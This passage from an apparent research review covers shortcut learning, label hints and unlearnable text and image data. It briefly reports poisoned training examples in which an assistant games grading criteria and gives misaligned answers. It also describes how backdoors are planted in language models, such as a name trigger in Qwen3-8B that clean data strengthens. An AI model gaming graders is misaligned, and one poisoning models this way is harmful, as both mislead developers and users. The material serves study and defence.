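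Research on images uses mutual information differently. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's internal features for clean images with its features for the altered versions. A low value here is a sign of unlearnability because it means the two sets of features have less in common. On CIFAR-10, the estimates were 0.71 for clean data, 0.67 for random noise, and between 0.50 and 0.64 for nine methods of making images unlearnable. Methods that reduced mutual information more also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

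Such features consist of many continuous numbers, so their mutual information is hard to estimate. Zhu and colleagues checked their results with four estimators, which gave different values but similar trends. The link between one substitute word and a label is much easier to calculate because it requires only a table of counts.

### Predicting the label from the substitute alone

A direct way to deal with rare words is to test the shortcut on new examples. The researcher keeps only the substitute words and labels from the altered texts, trains a simple classifier on some of these pairs, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy is about 50% for the unique words, because every word in the test set is new, and 95% for the mixed symbols.

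Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, applied the same principle to shortcuts that nobody had planted. In their task, a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two further statements connects them. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. But a version of BERT given only the two statements still reached 71%. Without the claim and the reason, it could not have been following the argument, so most of the original score could come from wording.

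Much of the signal came from the word "not". Niven and Kao measure such cues by their coverage and productivity. Coverage is the share of examples in which only one of the two candidates contains the word, and productivity is the share of those examples in which that candidate is correct. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61%. When they balanced the test data by adding a negated version of each claim, with the correct answer switched, BERT's best score fell to 53%. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also applies coverage and productivity to pairs of words, accounting for the distance between them.

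In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the noise added to images, without the images themselves. Linear models fitted the noise from five attack settings with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for the clean images. These are training accuracies, so they don't rule out the unique-words problem. Yu and colleagues therefore generated noise with a simple pattern for each class, without any optimization, and found that it worked as well as noise from existing attacks.

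A shortcut can exist even when a simple classifier scores poorly. Zhu and colleagues point out that a linear model separates some effective image noise no more easily than clean images. Similarly, a text classifier that treats each word separately could miss a shortcut that lies in a combination of words.

### The z-statistic

Mutual information and held-out accuracy describe a whole set of substitutes. To pick out individual words, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test whether a word goes with a label more often than chance would explain. If a word occurs $n$ times, and a share $\hat{p}$ of those occurrences are in texts with the label, then

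$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share expected if the word and the label are unrelated, which is 1/2 for two balanced classes and 1/3 for three. If a planted word occurs 500 times, always in the same one of two balanced classes, its z-statistic is

$$z = \frac{1 - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/500}} \approx 22.4$$

A word that occurs only once scores 1. In balanced data, pointwise mutual information depends only on $\hat{p}$, so it would rank these two words equally.

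Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some high values by chance. To correct for this in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, Gardner and colleagues divided their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary. This puts the threshold at a z-statistic of about 5. With two balanced classes, a word that always appears with the same label needs 25 occurrences to reach it. That number comes from a normal approximation that is accurate only for large counts, and an exact calculation would require just 22.

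The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence that a word and a label are linked, not the strength of the link. If a word occurs 10,000 times, with 52.5% of those occurrences in one of two balanced classes, its z-statistic is 5, the same as for a word that occurs 25 times, always in the same class. It therefore helps to report $\hat{p}$ and $n$ alongside $z$.

The z-statistic has an important advantage over measures based on the substitutes alone because it counts every occurrence of a word in the dataset, and a model in training isn't told which words are substitutes. Suppose a search puts a word into 500 positive texts, but the word already occurs in 250 other positive texts and 250 negative ones. The word predicts the label perfectly among the substitutions, but only 75% of its occurrences in the full dataset are in positive texts. If the z-statistic is calculated from the full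 counts (750 out of 1,000), it falls from 22.4 to 15.8.

High z-statistics can also come from words that express an opinion. Gardner and colleagues call even the link between "amazing" and positive reviews spurious, because a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Wang and Culotta would count such a link as genuine. Someone measuring a planted shortcut can avoid this dispute by comparing the z-statistics before and after the alteration.

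### From a statistical link to a model's behaviour

All these measures describe the data, but a model may not use every correlation between words and labels in the data. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving trained models a single word in place of a full sentence pair. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the low-scoring words did. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

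*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) examines models that classify computer code and had learned unintended triggers, short pieces of code that push the models towards a particular label. It reports that removing the token with a high z-statistic from a trigger weakened the trigger far more than removing other tokens.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found that classifiers do not always rely on features linked to a label. They used Fisher's exact test to find such features and kept only those whose link also appeared in a second part of the data. They then had a language model edit each text to remove the feature while keeping the text's meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. On MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten features they tested, and RoBERTa, a related model, relied on six. On film reviews, they found no features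 that the model relied on.

Planted words are usually linked to a label much more strongly than natural ones. Ravuru and Srivastava report that "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradictions in MNLI, meaning the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. In the mixed-symbols dataset, "@" has an odds ratio of 361 for the negative label. A model is more likely to exploit a link that strong, but checking whether it does requires a trained model.

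### What planted shortcuts reveal

That check is easier in controlled experiments, because the researchers choose the shortcut and know where it is. Mateos Salles and colleagues added one date to each IMDb training review in a chosen class, then fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. When they added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, the model assigned 24,686 of them to the chosen class, compared with 14,003 for a model trained without the dates.

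In further tests they altered half the texts of a class more heavily, adding tokens equal to 10% of each text's length. They then compared accuracy on test texts with and without these additions. With the smallest LoRA setting, the gap was about 11.6 percentage points whether the tokens were at the beginning, at the end or in random places. This suggests that the late positions in Li and colleagues' classification data came from their search method, and that the shortcut did not depend on those positions. A model with 24 billion parameters had a similar gap of 12.3 points.

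In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested shortcuts that varied widely in concentration. They used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and short comments from Go Emotions, a dataset labelled by emotion. One shortcut was the word "honestly", which appeared more often as the rating or the intensity of the emotion rose. Another used 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". The most varied shortcut began each text with "I wrote this review in" and a place name. The place name came more often from a list of 150 countries for high labels and from a list of 60 cities for low labels. The test texts used countries and cities that had not appeared in training.

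The researchers then reversed the link between shortcut and label in a second test set. The table shows how far each model's macro F1 fell from the ordinary test set to the reversed one. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, "honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
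| Yelp, 15 phrases | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Yelp, countries and cities | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Go Emotions, "honestly" | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Go Emotions, 15 phrases | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Go Emotions, countries and cities | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

BERT lost about as much with the place names as with "honestly", although any five countries made up only about 3% of the country names used. The names in the test were new, so BERT must have learned to distinguish countries from cities as groups. Low token concentration therefore does not prove that there is no shortcut. Even the unique words in the invented dataset could act as a shortcut if one class used only countries and the other only cities. A simple classifier that treats each word as a separate symbol would miss this, so the held-out test should also include one that uses pretrained word embeddings.

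The place names affected the Llama models much less, especially on Go Emotions. However, larger models were not consistently less affected. Llama 2 13B had the largest drop in the table, with "honestly" on Yelp, though it was not statistically significant.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts that counting single words could not reveal. In one version, the order of two special tokens indicated the label. Each token was equally common with both labels, so its z-statistic would be close to 0. In another version, a token indicated the label only if a certain second token was also present. LSTM and BERT models learned every shortcut, with at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts whose labels depended on the planted tokens. Models trained without the shortcuts scored 50% on the same texts, which confirmed that nothing else in the texts predicted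 the label.

A shortcut can also be too rare for the z-statistic to detect. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. They inserted actors' names into the reviews, linking one actor with positive reviews and another with negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping in the name linked to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.

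They also tried weaker links, with each name in 0.1% of the reviews. When 80% of a name's appearances had the expected label, the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. In a training set of 24,862 reviews, that is about 20 of 25 appearances, for a z-statistic of only 3. A test with Gardner and colleagues' strict threshold would not have flagged the name.

These experiments measure how a model behaves when the planted word is present, not its accuracy on clean test data. Eshuijs and colleagues' model still classified 77% of reviews correctly when the reviews kept their original names. Bastings and colleagues' models lost at most 0.6 percentage points on clean test data, averaged over the shortcuts for each dataset. Five-sixths of the examples in their training sets came from the original data, where the planted tokens did not reveal the label, so the models still had to learn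 the task.

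## Fixed symbols as hints, and how much of the data must carry them

The models in these last experiments stayed accurate on clean text because most of their training texts were unaltered. So whether a dataset is unlearnable depends on how many of its texts carry the shortcut, as well as how well the shortcut predicts the label. Li and colleagues studied this with a much simpler alteration than the word swaps their search had produced.

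### From substitute words to fixed symbols

In the most effective sets of swaps, a few words accounted for most of the substitutions in each class, and the classes shared none of these words. If this pattern makes text unlearnable, an owner can skip the search and use any word, as long as it always goes with the same class. Li and colleagues tested this idea with label hints, which add one fixed symbol to every text of a class. Label hints have a vocabulary overlap of 0, like the best sets, and raise the token concentration to 1 in every class.

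In SQuAD, the search had put the same few words beside the answers. The simplified version uses a fixed symbol as an answer hint, placed next to the correct answer in the passage.

Hints also do less damage to the text. In the sentence where the search replaced "lightness" with "commander-in-chief", the label hint only changes the final full stop to "!". Li and colleagues used letters such as "a" and "b" in their main experiments, but report the same outcome with "!" and "@", which readers are less likely to notice.

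Label hints kept BERT from learning the task when it was fine-tuned on SST-2, and answer hints did the same to RoBERTa, which has 125 million parameters, on SQuAD. Learning was measured by accuracy and by F1, which scores the overlap between the predicted answer and the correct one. The pattern behind the hints came from an LSTM and BiDAF, which are far smaller and built differently, so a data owner can use hints without knowing which model someone will train on the text. Label hints worked equally well with the symbol at the beginning, middle or end of the text.

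Hints give little protection unless many people use the same symbol for the same class, because a model can't learn what "@" stands for from a single post. Each person also has to know which label the trainer will give their text, which is easy enough for a film review. Answer hints are harder to use because someone who publishes a passage can rarely foresee the questions a trainer will pair with it.

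### A hint on one class only

Li and colleagues also tested whether a data owner could protect a single sensitive class. They inserted the letter "a" into the AG-News articles labelled "World" and left the other three classes unaltered. After fine-tuning on this data, BERT had an accuracy of 0.015 on clean World articles and 0.93 on the others.

Random guessing would give 25%, so BERT had learned to rule out the World label when the planted letter was missing. In training, the letter appeared in every World article and in no others. Giving an article without the letter any probability of being World raised the loss, so training pushed that probability towards zero regardless of the article's subject. The model still had to use the words to tell sports, business and science apart, because no symbol distinguished them. It therefore assigns a clean World article, which lacks the letter, to one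 of those three classes.

When every class carries hints, the model is never trained on a text without one, so the training data doesn't determine how it will label clean texts. If it gave every clean review the same label, it would score about 50% on a balanced two-class test.

The planted letter, "a", is also a common word in ordinary news, including clean World articles, yet BERT hardly ever labelled those articles World. It had apparently learned to recognise the planted letter by its odd place in the sentence. Counting every "a" in the dataset would therefore have underestimated this shortcut.

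*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports a similar result for unlearnable images. When its method altered only one class, accuracy fell mainly for that class and stayed largely stable for the rest.

Li and colleagues conclude that users could make a sensitive class unlearnable by agreeing on a symbol. Their experiment covers only full agreement, in which every World article carries the letter. Suppose a tenth of the World articles lack it. The training articles without the letter then include one World article for every ten sports articles, so the model can no longer rule out World when the letter is missing. It has to learn the class from its wording, with a tenth of the usual examples. It would also tend to underestimate the odds of World by a factor of ten on a test set where the classes are equally common. That bias might keep accuracy on World articles low, but it is a much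 weaker obstacle to learning than having the letter in every World article.

### When some of the texts are clean

To find out what happens when only some people use hints, Li and colleagues added hints to a random share of the training texts. They measured how much a model's test score changed when they included these texts in the training data, then repeated this with the unaltered texts.

| Dataset and share of texts chosen | Change from adding them with hints | Change from adding them unaltered |
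|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 95% | +1 point | +6 points |
| SST-2, 90% | +1 point | +4 points |
| SST-2, 80% | 0 points | +2 points |
| SQuAD, 80% | −9 points | +12 points |

On SST-2, the hints removed most of what the texts would have contributed, but that contribution was small. BERT trained on only 5% of the reviews came within 6 points of its accuracy on the full unaltered data. A trainer with a pretrained model and a small clean dataset therefore loses little when everyone else's reviews carry hints. The differences are also small enough for chance variation between training runs to matter, especially at 80%, where the whole effect is 2 points.

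The paper's abstract says that hints work "even if only a small proportion of users implement them". The experiment doesn't support this, because the smallest share it tested was 80%. It also measured whether the altered texts were useful to the model rather than whether the model failed. On SST-2, the model never did worse with the altered texts than without them.

### Why clean texts make a model learn the meaning

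Take a dataset with two equally common labels, and suppose that a share $\alpha$ of its texts carry label hints. A model that has learned the hints, and nothing else, labels those texts almost perfectly, so its loss on them is close to zero. The clean texts have no symbol and come with both labels, so the hints are no help there. The best the model can do is to give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Its average loss over the whole dataset is then

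$$(1-\alpha)\ln 2$$

This loss is about 0.14 when 80% of the reviews carry hints and 0.035 when 95% do. Even when it is small, all of it comes from the clean reviews, and the model can reduce it only by using their words. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the model until it can classify clean reviews by their words. The test reviews also lack symbols, so what the model has learned from the clean reviews applies to them. When every review carries a hint, no such loss remains, and the model learns nothing more.

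*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* gives a more general version of this argument. Let $L_c$ be the average loss on the clean examples and $L_u$ the average loss on the altered ones. The training loss weights them by their shares of the data, so its gradient is

$$\nabla L = \alpha\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c$$

A small training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$, which changes the clean loss by approximately

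$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\,\nabla L_c \cdot \big[\alpha\nabla L_u + (1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero and the first term disappears:

$$\Delta L_c = -\eta(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

The clean loss still falls at every step, only more slowly. With 80% of the data altered, each step makes a fifth of the progress it would make on clean data alone. But the full dataset is five times as large as its clean part, so one pass takes five times as many steps, and the model learns about as much from the clean examples as it would in one pass over them alone. If the number of steps is fixed, the model learns less from them.

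The assumption of right angles holds only part of the time. The paper compared gradients for clean CIFAR-10 images with gradients for the same images altered by eight methods. Their cosine similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73 before training. It came close to 1 for several methods in the first few epochs (passes through the data), and was within 0.1 of zero for all eight by the tenth. Early in training, the altered images therefore push the model in a direction that also helps with clean ones. The networks were trained only on altered images, so the comparison doesn't directly test the mixed case in the theorem.

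### Adding little and doing harm

There is much better evidence that altered texts add little to a model than that they harm a model also trained on clean data. The first effect lets owners keep their texts from being useful. The second could let a few contributors spoil a dataset that is mostly other people's.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses the first effect to define success. If 70% of the examples are altered, a model should perform as if it had trained on only the other 30%. The paper's own method comes fairly close. With 90% of CIFAR-10 altered, a network reached 74.81% accuracy, compared with 68.78% when it trained on only the clean 10%. The 45,000 altered images helped, but less than another 5,000 clean images would have.

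Other image methods give similar results. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) varied the number of clean classes in a dataset of pet photographs and found that the altered classes contributed almost nothing to the model. It concludes that the technique protects only the people who use it. In *When Priors Backfire*, adding altered images to clean ones generally raised accuracy slightly. The paper's own method was a partial exception, because accuracy was slightly lower than with clean training when the method altered 10% to 30% of the images.

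Li and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 9 points lower on SQuAD with the altered texts than without them, which is evidence of harm. They don't explain why this result differs from the one on SST-2. Slower learning from the clean passages could be part of the reason if training stopped too soon. One result from one model at one level of coverage is weak evidence that answer hints generally do damage.

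A different kind of alteration provides stronger evidence of harm. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) alters images to increase the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on the data. In practice, this makes images of different classes look more alike to a network. With half of CIFAR-10 altered, a network trained on all the images reached 69.68% accuracy, more than 21 points below the 91.16% reached by one trained on only the clean half.

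Such images conflict with the clean ones because similar images now have different labels. A review with a label hint creates no such conflict, because its words still match its label and a model that learned from them would learn something true. The same paper found that error-minimizing noise of the 2021 kind could even improve accuracy when mixed with clean images. Text alterations that work differently from label hints can also do harm at low coverage. Zhao and colleagues report that altering only 20% of a set of science questions cut accuracy from 91.7% to 49.2%.

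### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

When a model trains on a mixture of clean and hinted reviews, it may learn to classify clean reviews by their meaning but still rely on the symbols where they appear. Someone could then change its prediction for a negative review by adding "!" to the end. That would be a backdoor, which accuracy on clean test data would not reveal. Li and colleagues did not test for one, but Bastings and colleagues' models had classified clean text with good accuracy while using planted tokens almost perfectly.

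Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. Poisoned examples that had little effect alone produced a strong backdoor when the researchers mixed them with clean ones.

Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of these replies, all plain lists of integers with no German, and trained a second copy, the student, on them. Earlier research had shown that a student can learn a teacher's behavior from such unrelated data if both start from the same model.

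The student never answered ordinary questions in German after training on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture used produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

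They found the same effect in three other settings.

| What the model learned to do | Trigger | Rate with poisoned data alone | Rate with clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | The name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answer like someone from the 19th century | The name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Give misaligned answers | An instruction to pass the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Label other digits as 7 | A white patch on the image | 9.8% | 60.5% |

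For the 19th-century persona, the poisoned examples gave Michael outdated bird names when he asked for a bird, and the clean examples gave other users current ones. The researchers kept 600 poisoned examples and added 20,000 clean ones.

In the third experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the criteria for its tasks after being instructed that passing the grading script was its only goal. Developers use such instructions in the hope that a model will associate the bad behaviour with them and behave well without them. The total stayed at 970 examples, and the model became most misaligned when 20% to 27% of them were poisoned. Its rate of misaligned answers under an ordinary prompt stayed near that of the untrained model. The effect is smaller than the others, but it matters for safety testing because a test of the poisoned examples alone would have found almost nothing.

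The last experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The network learned to label these digits as 7 when they had the patch, with or without clean data in training. When 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 were added, it also labelled patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although those digits had never carried the patch in training. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate for those digits to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which digits the clean images showed.

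The researchers explain the effect with a simple regression model that has one feature for the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger. In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so either could account for the German teacher's influence. The model's penalty for large changes favours the task, which is much the larger feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the teacher's influence, so the model has to attribute the German to the name. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

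$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the resistance to changing the task's weight and the trigger's weight. With the illustrative values that Clarke and colleagues use ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 0.76.

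If the clean data is unrelated to the task, $q$ is 0 and adding more of it changes nothing. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions did reduce German answers to 0%. Removing the names from the prompts had the same effect. But the formula can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

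This backdoor changes what a model does when the trigger is present, while unlearnability is poor performance on text without the hint. Clean examples can strengthen the backdoor and undo unlearnability, both because they separate two features that otherwise occur together. From the clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' data, a model can learn that the task alone doesn't lead to German, and from those in data with label hints, it can learn that the words of a review predict its label even without a symbol.

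Backdoors and label hints also need very different amounts of altered data. Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor in every model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. A backdoor only has to add a response to a rare trigger, and ordinary text seldom contradicts that response. Label hints have to keep a model from learning a task that every clean example teaches, and on SST-2 they failed even when 95% of the reviews carried them.

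## Why a model learns the planted word instead of the meaning

When every training review carries a label hint, its other words still predict the label as well as they did before. A model could learn from both, but BERT, trained on such reviews, did badly on clean ones. A two-feature model that can be solved by hand explains part of this failure and shows what else an explanation needs.

### Two features that both predict the label

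Let the label $y$ be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Suppose the model receives two numbers for each review, a hint feature equal to $2y$ and a meaning feature equal to $0.5y$. Each predicts the label perfectly, but the hint feature is four times as large to reflect that, in real text, a hint is identical in every review of its class. Reviewers express approval in thousands of ways, so any one opinion word affects the average gradient only through the few reviews that contain it.

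A logistic model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Its margin is

$$m = y\,(w_h \cdot 2y + w_m \cdot 0.5y) = 2w_h + 0.5w_m$$

The model gives the correct label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, so it labels the review correctly whenever the margin is above zero. Its loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_h} = -\frac{2}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_m} = -\frac{0.5}{1+e^{m}}$$

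The gradients for both weights contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the correct label, whichever feature that confidence comes from. Once the planted word has made the loss small, the weight on meaning almost stops growing too.

If both weights start at zero, they stay in the same ratio as their gradients, so $w_h = 2c$ and $w_m = 0.5c$ for some $c$ that grows during training. The hint then contributes $4c$ to the margin and the meaning contributes $0.25c$, so the hint accounts for 16/17 of the margin.

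Suppose training continues until the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, which takes a margin of about 4.6. If the hint is then removed, the margin drops to a seventeenth of that, and the probability to 0.57. The same model trained for as long on reviews without hints would reach 0.84, so the hint has slowed the learning of meaning considerably. Further training barely helps, because the margin grows only with the logarithm of training time. Raising the probability without the hint to 0.99 would take about $10^{32}$ times as long.

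Accuracy depends only on which label is more probable, so this model, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.57, would still classify every clean review correctly. Vanishing gradients therefore explain the model's uncertainty about clean text, but not its errors.

### From an unsure model to a wrong one

Noise in the hint feature can turn weak predictions into errors, because the large weight on the hint magnifies it. For example, the part of a network that responds to a final "!" may also respond a little to other punctuation. If clean reviews produce random values in the hint feature, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls to about 60%. A model trained without hints would put no weight on that feature and would still score 100%. Noise in the meaning feature isn't enough to cause these errors, because its small weight shrinks the noise as much as the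 signal.

A bias in the hint feature does more damage. It outweighs the meaning if the full stop at the end of every clean review shifts the feature in one direction by just over 0.125, a sixteenth of the hint's size. The model then gives every review the same label and scores 50% on a balanced test.

The meaning may also be harder to learn than a single ready-made number, because a network has to build it from combinations of words, which takes several layers of weights. We can imitate two layers by replacing $w_m$ with a product $uv$ and starting $u$ at 0.01 and $v$ at −0.008, as random initialization might. The product starts with the wrong sign, and both weights change slowly because each one's gradient is proportional to the other weight. When the hint has brought the model to 99% confidence, $uv$ is still negative, so the model mislabels every clean review. If the model were trained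 on meaning alone, $uv$ would turn positive in about a sixth of that time.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies datasets in which most examples carry a shortcut but some contradict it. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output for another. The kernel separates what a network learns into independent patterns, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$. In a very wide network trained on squared error with learning rate $\eta$, the error left in a pattern after time $t$ is proportional to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. A shortcut shared by most examples has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it early.

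An early start would not matter if the other features eventually caught up. Lim and colleagues show that they may not. Treating the data as clusters whose centres lie at right angles, they find that a linear network trained to its optimum gives cluster $k$ a weight of size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\|\mu_k\|}{V + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre, and $V$ is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 90% of the data and another with 10%, both with centres at distance 1. If $V$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.64 and 0.17. If $V$ is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, so the larger cluster has almost no advantage left.

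A small nonlinear network trained on points in a plane behaved the same way. Earlier researchers had attributed shortcut learning mainly to gradient descent's tendency to favour large margins, but Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts could dominate even when training penalised large margins. Their only real data were images, such as photographs of birds in which 95% of waterbirds appeared in front of water, so the theory supports the general mechanism but doesn't directly cover a text dataset in which every example contains a hint.

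### The "unlearnable state"

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from vanishing gradients than the two-feature model supports. They argue that a network first learns to predict the label from the planted feature. Once it can do this with near certainty, the loss and gradient are close to zero on every text containing that feature. They call this an "unlearnable state" and write that, since the model no longer changes in response to the data, "we can ensure that there is no information leakage".

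Li and colleagues' evidence is the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. When they fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 reviews with label hints, the norm fell to almost zero after about 250 training steps, and clean test accuracy did not improve later in training. An LSTM trained on the first set of word swaps had tiny gradients almost from the start. They suggest that a network that starts with random parameters picks up class-wide patterns easily, whereas BERT first has to overcome what it learned in pretraining.

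The BERT measurement is good evidence that learning nearly stops. The LSTM result is harder to interpret. An untrained network predicts at about chance level, so a low loss can't explain its small gradients. They may be small because changing the network's parameters hardly affects its output yet, which has nothing to do with the planted words.

Neither measurement shows that no information leaks. A trained model's parameters are the sum of its starting parameters and all its updates:

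$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Small updates after step 250 don't undo the earlier ones. If each batch held 32 reviews, BERT would have processed 8,000 reviews by then. In the two-feature model, the weight on meaning has still reached 0.54 when the model becomes 99% confident, about a sixth of what it would reach after equally long training on meaning alone.

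The claim also matters for privacy. Li and colleagues point out that networks can memorise names and addresses from their training data. A model could memorise an address in its first hundred training steps and still classify film reviews badly, so neither a small gradient nor a low test score can rule out memorisation. Testing for it would require trying to extract the details from the trained model.

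### What a low test score can hide

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks learn anything useful from unlearnable images. They trained ResNet-18 on altered versions of CIFAR-10 and saved the network after every epoch. In each saved network, they kept the layers that extract features and replaced only the last layer, which turns those features into a label. They then trained the new layer on 5,000 clean images. If the network had learned only the shortcut, its features should have been no more useful than those of an untrained network.

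| Alteration | Test accuracy after ordinary training | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained features, for comparison | – | 35.97% |
| Error-minimizing noise, one pattern per class | 14.49% | 34.09% |
| Error-minimizing noise, one pattern per image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| One altered pixel per class | 15.35% | 47.70% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
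| Error-maximizing noise | 7.96% | 69.99% |

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that six of the eleven datasets they tested produced features at least 10 points better than untrained ones. With random noise, ordinary test accuracy was no better than guessing, yet the network had learned features that supported almost 67% accuracy. They conclude that low test accuracy does not prove that the original data is protected.

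Error-minimizing noise was much better at keeping the network from learning useful features. With one pattern per class, the retrained network did slightly worse than the untrained one. This favours Li and colleagues' argument, since their word search is derived from that method. But a label hint is an arbitrary symbol assigned to a class, so it is more like the random patterns, which left more useful features than any other class-wide alteration in the table.

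The table also gives the best result from any point in training. For random and autoregressive noise, the useful features appeared in the first epochs and later deteriorated. This fits the objection that early updates carry information, but someone who kept only the final network would recover less. The test has little practical value for a trainer anyway, because Yu and colleagues reached 82.6% accuracy by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10, which is also 5,000 images.

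A text version of this experiment would need a different baseline, because BERT has useful features before fine-tuning. The researcher would have to compare a BERT fine-tuned on reviews with planted words to the original BERT, after giving each a new last layer. Information about individual reviews would require a separate test.

### What image experiments add

Most of the remaining evidence on the mechanism comes from images, where researchers can subtract the clean image from the altered one and study the planted pattern alone. Yu and colleagues' linear models could sort such patterns by class because the patterns are linearly separable or nearly so, which means that flat boundaries in pixel space divide the classes completely or almost completely.

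To test whether separability was enough to make data unlearnable, they generated patterns without optimization and without using the images. For each class, they placed random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, then stretched each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels. Adding these patterns faintly to CIFAR-10 cut ResNet-18's test accuracy from 94.69% to 13.54%. Generating the patterns took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise.

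Without the patches, the patterns were just as separable, but test accuracy stayed high when training used random cropping and flipping. A shortcut therefore has to survive whatever the trainer does to the data, as well as being simple. It doesn't have to be linearly separable. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' experiments, a linear model fitted autoregressive noise, in which each pixel depends on its neighbours, with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images. Yet the noise reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.77%. Earlier work had found that a two-layer convolutional network could separate the noise, so a shortcut probably only has to be simple for the network being trained.

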